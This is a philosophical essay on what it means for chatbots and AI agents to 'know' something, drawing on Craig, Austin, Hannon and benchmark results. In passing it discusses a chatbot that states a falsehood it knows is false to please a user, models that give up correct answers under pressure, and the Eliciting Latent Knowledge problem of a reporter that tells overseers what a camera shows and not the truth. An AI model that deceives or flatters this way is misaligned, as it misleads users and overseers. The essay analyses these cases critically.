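The British philosopher Edward Craig took this approach to human knowledge in his 1990 book *Knowledge and the State of Nature*. He asked why people would want such a word at all, instead of looking for a definition. Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, explain his answer. Imagine a small community whose members cooperate, talk face to face, and depend on one another for information because they have different skills. A woman on the ground wants to find out whether a tiger is approaching the village, and a man at the top of a tree can see further than she can. Craig thought that people need a way to flag good informants like him, and that this is the core of our concept of knowledge. In his account, a good informant typically:

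- is as likely to be right as the person asking needs;
- is honest;
- can get her to believe the answer;
- is available to her when she needs him;
- speaks in a way she can understand;
- has some feature she can detect that goes with being right, such as being up a tree.

These are not conditions in a definition, and people can still use the concept when some are missing. The standard rises when people start recommending informants to others. If I tell strangers that someone knows the way, I can't tell how much they have at stake, so I should recommend only someone who is very likely to be right. A person who is right by luck isn't worth recommending, which would explain why readers agree that Gettier's Smith doesn't know. Craig tells this as a story about how the concept arose, but he doesn't mean it happened at some point in prehistory. He thinks people are in the woman's position every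 day.

Michael Hannon, in *What's the point of knowledge?* (2019), develops this into a general approach he calls "function-first epistemology". He argues that we use the concept of knowledge to identify reliable informants, and that doing so is vital to human survival and cooperation. Someone who needs to ask a question can't check the reply against the truth, so she needs some other reason to trust the source.

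Not every use of "know" fits this account. A historian who says that Galileo knew in 1616 that the Earth goes round the sun isn't suggesting that anyone consult him. *Who knows what?* draws on how people coordinate and compete to argue that identifying informants isn't even the main function of the concept. For example, a company may want to find out whether a rival knows about its new product, though it would never ask the rival about the product. Other philosophers think the main point of saying "she knows" is to signal that we can stop inquiring, or to give an assurance. Kusch and McKenna reply on Craig's behalf that a concept can have several functions, none more basic than the rest, as a Swiss Army knife has a blade and a saw. This seems right, and perhaps only some of the functions carry over to language models.

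### Choosing whom to ask

Chatbots easily meet several of Craig's conditions, since they are available at any hour, easy to understand and often persuasive. It is harder to tell when a chatbot is likely to be right. People tend to hesitate when they are unsure, and their jobs suggest what they know about, but a chatbot may write just as confidently whether or not it has mastered the subject. Users therefore need other signs, such as its record on similar questions and whether it declines to answer when it lacks the information.

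Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed a test of both. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources, and a model can decline to answer. In the 2026 version, reported in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, answering 79% of all the questions correctly. Its net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, was 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. So on more than half of the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer when it could have declined. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did this on only 4% of the questions they didn't get right.

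That low figure doesn't by itself make the Gemini models better informants, because a good informant has to have answers as well as recognise when it lacks them. A model that declined every question would score 0% and be useless. The next-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably knows much less than Claude.

These percentages may be enough for a user with one question, but the word "know" is useful for recommendations that pass from person to person, since hardly anyone passes on a table of error rates. "Ask Maria, she knows the tax rules" is short, and it lets the listener assume that Maria is good enough for most purposes. "Ask the chatbot, it knows the capitals" can be useful in the same way if the chatbot is that reliable about capitals. Recommending a chatbot because it "knows things" in general would be much riskier.

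### Deciding when to stop checking

If a colleague says that Maria knows the combination to the safe, everyone can stop looking for the paper it's written on. Whether people can also stop looking once a chatbot has answered depends on how often it is wrong when it does answer, and on how much harm a mistake would do. Going by the figures for Claude, about one in eight of its definite answers was wrong. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that were too easy for current models, so the error rate for capital cities should be far lower. A tourist can reasonably trust a chatbot that says Australia's capital is Canberra, but a pharmacist shouldn't rely on one for an unusual dose without looking it up.

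Saying that Maria knows the combination also implies that we can ask her again next week. But companies regularly replace the model behind a chatbot, and users may not notice that the track record they rely on belongs to the old one. A second opinion from another chatbot is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two chatbots that learned from much the same text may share a mistake, just as two witnesses who read the same newspaper may.

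Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that knowledge requires a reflective grasp of why something is true, as well as reliability. On this view, models pass on information whose basis people have already established. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now that models prove new theorems. Hila also warns that people who rely on models for correct answers will lose the incentive to understand those answers. This is a danger even if models do know things.

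### Predicting what it will do

If the man in the tree knows where the tiger is, we can predict which path he will take home. Craig didn't want to start from this use of "know" because he found it hard to say how common the wish to explain other people's behaviour is. But Kusch and McKenna point out that one use leads naturally to the other.

The use of "know" to predict behaviour carries over to AI agents, even when they are unwilling to tell us anything. Suppose two companies use agents to negotiate a contract, and the buyer's highest acceptable price has leaked to the seller's agent. The buyer doesn't intend to ask that agent for information, but still has good reason to ask whether it knows the price, because an agent that knows the price will probably hold out for it. MacBain (2004), in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, discusses the human version of this case,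 a person who knows something and won't tell anyone. MacBain defends Craig by arguing that such a person *should* share the information, which doesn't seem to apply to the negotiating agent. The case is easier to explain if prediction is a separate use of the word.

The prediction works only if the information affects what the agent does in a range of situations. If the leaked price is in the agent's files but never influences its offers, describing the agent as knowing the price will mislead the buyer about what it will offer.

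### Telling a lie from an honest mistake

The philosopher J. L. Austin wrote in *Other Minds* (1946) that someone who states something they don't believe is lying, while someone who believes it but isn't sure may be misleading their listener but isn't exactly lying.

To accuse someone of lying, we have to compare what they say with what they believe. In the cases that worry people most, the speaker knows the truth and says something else. Suppose two chatbots both tell a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney. One has learned the wrong city. The other has learned that it is Canberra but writes "Sydney" because the user seems to want that answer. Their replies are identical, but correcting the first chatbot requires better information, while correcting the second requires different training. We can't describe this difference without distinguishing what a model knows from what it says.

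The gap is necessary for calling a model a liar, but not sufficient. In experiments on hidden knowledge, a probe could pick out an answer from some models' internal activity even though the models never wrote it, which looks more like a failure of recall than a lie. To call the second chatbot a liar, we would need evidence that it used the information about Canberra to produce a reply meant to make the user believe otherwise.

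*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, is about how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, viewers will think it is still there. But that part of the system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, because it had to predict the effects of the thief's actions.

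Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter" that uses the network's activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can train it only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates what the network has worked out, while the other gives the answer that a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ when a thief fakes what the camera shows, which is when people most need a correct answer.

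Christiano and colleagues do all this without defining "know". They concentrate on cases where it seems clear that the network has the information, and they reject a training method if they can describe a plausible case of this kind in which it produces the wrong reporter. Gettier used clear examples in a similar way, and the approach makes sense as long as proposed methods keep failing in clear cases. It helps less when a network's representation of the vault doesn't correspond to "diamond" or "picture". Researchers may then need to decide what counts as a correct translation before they can say whether the network knows the diamond is gone.

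### Giving one's word

Austin wrote, "When I say 'I know', I *give others my word*," and compared this with promising. If I say only that I fully intend to come, you can decide how much weight to give that, but if I promise, you are entitled to rely on me. Similarly, if I say only that I am sure the bridge is open, you can decide whether to accept it. If I say I know it is open, you may rely on me and tell others that *you* know, and I may be responsible if you get into trouble.

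Austin's claim about giving one's word covers only "I know", in the first person and the present tense. Saying "she knows" doesn't give anyone *her* word. So even if a chatbot gives no real assurance when it writes "I know", it could still be true that it knows.

However, the remark suggests an argument that a model's output isn't testimony. People who testify take responsibility for what they say, and they can lose their reputation if it turns out to be false. A chatbot has no such stake in its answer, and the company that runs it often warns users that it makes mistakes. If nobody takes responsibility for the answer, the user has only evidence, as when she reads a clock. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) mentions this comparison and quotes Craig's distinction between "a person's telling me something" and my being able to tell something by observing him. It adds that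 some animal signals don't fit clearly into either category, and that models may be more like these signals than like clocks.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2026) replies that people already treat chatbots as informants. They challenge a chatbot's answers, accept its corrections and get frustrated when it is evasive, and nobody does this with a thermometer. Petruzella is mainly concerned with what AI systems write about their own inner states, and thinks it inconsistent to accept their word about history while refusing even to consider their word about themselves. Petruzella also asks why we continue our conversations with them at all if we are only pretending to exchange testimony.

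People may rely on chatbots because they are useful, whether or not anyone vouches for what they say. Treating chatbots as informants also doesn't show that they can do what informants do. A person who says "You're right, I was mistaken" usually has some reason for changing her mind, but a chatbot may write the same words after a user has talked it out of a correct answer. As long as chatbots do this, their corrections are less reliable than a person's.

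But a company is sometimes responsible for a model's output, just as a railway is responsible for its timetable even if no employee remembers writing a particular entry. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for information its chatbot gave a passenger. In such cases the output is something like testimony, though the testimony seems to be the company's rather than the model's. The case for calling it testimony is weaker when the owner of a general-purpose chatbot disclaims responsibility for mistakes.

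### Credit and blame

People also ask what someone knew in order to decide whether to blame them. A driver who crossed a weak bridge may have an excuse if she didn't know it was weak. Suppose an AI agent, while tidying a client's computer, deletes the only copy of a contract. Punishing the agent would be pointless, but it still matters whether it knew there was no other copy. If it had found this out and deleted the file anyway, the developer would need to explain why. If it had no way of finding out, the person who told it to tidy up may be more at fault. So this use carries over in part, because what the agent knew helps us decide which people to blame.

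The same is true of credit. We sometimes say that someone knew something to honour them, and it's doubtful that honouring a model this way achieves anything. But we may still want to say that the model worked out a proof, so that a mathematician who only typed the request doesn't get the credit. To deserve blame or praise itself, a model would probably need lasting commitments and some ability to respond to criticism, as well as the information.

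### What each use requires of a knower

If the point of the word "know" is to mark good sources of information, a source doesn't need to share in human life to know something. If an unseen sender's radio messages correctly predicted that a star would dim, the sender would be worth flagging as a source, whatever it turned out to be. This conclusion is awkward for Wittgenstein's followers, who hold that a word's meaning lies in its use.

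Craig himself might have hesitated to call a chatbot an informant. MacBain reports that he distinguished a mere source of information from an informant, a "co-operating member of our species" who understands why we are asking. If a woman asks the man in the tree about tigers because she wants to fetch water, he may add that there is a snake by the stream. A thermometer can't do this, but a chatbot often can. For example, it may tell someone who asks for Australia's capital while planning a visa application that she may be able to apply online. If Craig's requirement is meant to ensure that informants can adapt to our purposes, they don't seem to need to belong to our species. A critic could reply that cooperating means *sharing* a purpose and not only serving it, which returns us to the question of whether a knower needs aims of its own.

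If the purpose of "know" is to hold speakers to their word, knowing requires much more. The speaker has to keep track of what it has said, be able to defend it or take it back for good reasons, and have a standing with others that it can lose. This is close to the view of Sellars and Brandom, and today's chatbots meet these requirements poorly. The two views conflict only if "know" has a single purpose. If it has several, someone can recommend a chatbot to a tourist because it knows the capitals, and also deny that its "I know" gives the kind of assurance that a person's does.

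### When is it reasonable to say so?

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, suggest asking when it is reasonable to attribute mental states to a model, instead of whether it "really" understands. Like Dennett, they think we attribute beliefs and desires because this helps us predict behaviour, and they add that we can't observe these states even in other people. Thinking about what a model "knows" or "wants" can similarly help a user phrase a request, explain an error or judge how far to trust an answer. Attributing mental states would be less useful for landing a rover on Mars, where engineers do better with physics. Scientists may also have reason to avoid such talk where it helps everyone else, because they want explanations that fit their other theories.

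This sensibly avoids an argument about the word "really", but usefulness can be a poor guide to truth. Van Dijk and colleagues mention that people may find consolation in a chatbot that imitates someone who has died. The consolation may be valuable, but it is no evidence that the chatbot cares about them. The proposal works better for "know", because calling a chatbot knowledgeable helps us choose a source only if the chatbot tends to be right. Van Dijk and colleagues also exaggerate how little we can find out about models. Researchers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour, and the case of the stolen diamond shows why behaviour alone may not be enough.

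The word "know" can also mislead, because we expect certain abilities to go together in people. Someone who can explain a difficult proof can nearly always do simple sums, so a listener who hears that a chatbot "knows mathematics" may not think to check its addition. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports on a Google DeepMind test of how consistently models get easy questions right. The best model scored 92.4%, which is good, but we would be surprised if a mathematician got a simple sum right one day and wrong the next.

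Avoiding the word "know" wouldn't remove this danger, since a confident, well-written answer can mislead a user who has never wondered whether chatbots know things. But being specific would help. "It knows the capitals, but check its sums" is more informative than either "It knows a lot" or "It doesn't really know anything".
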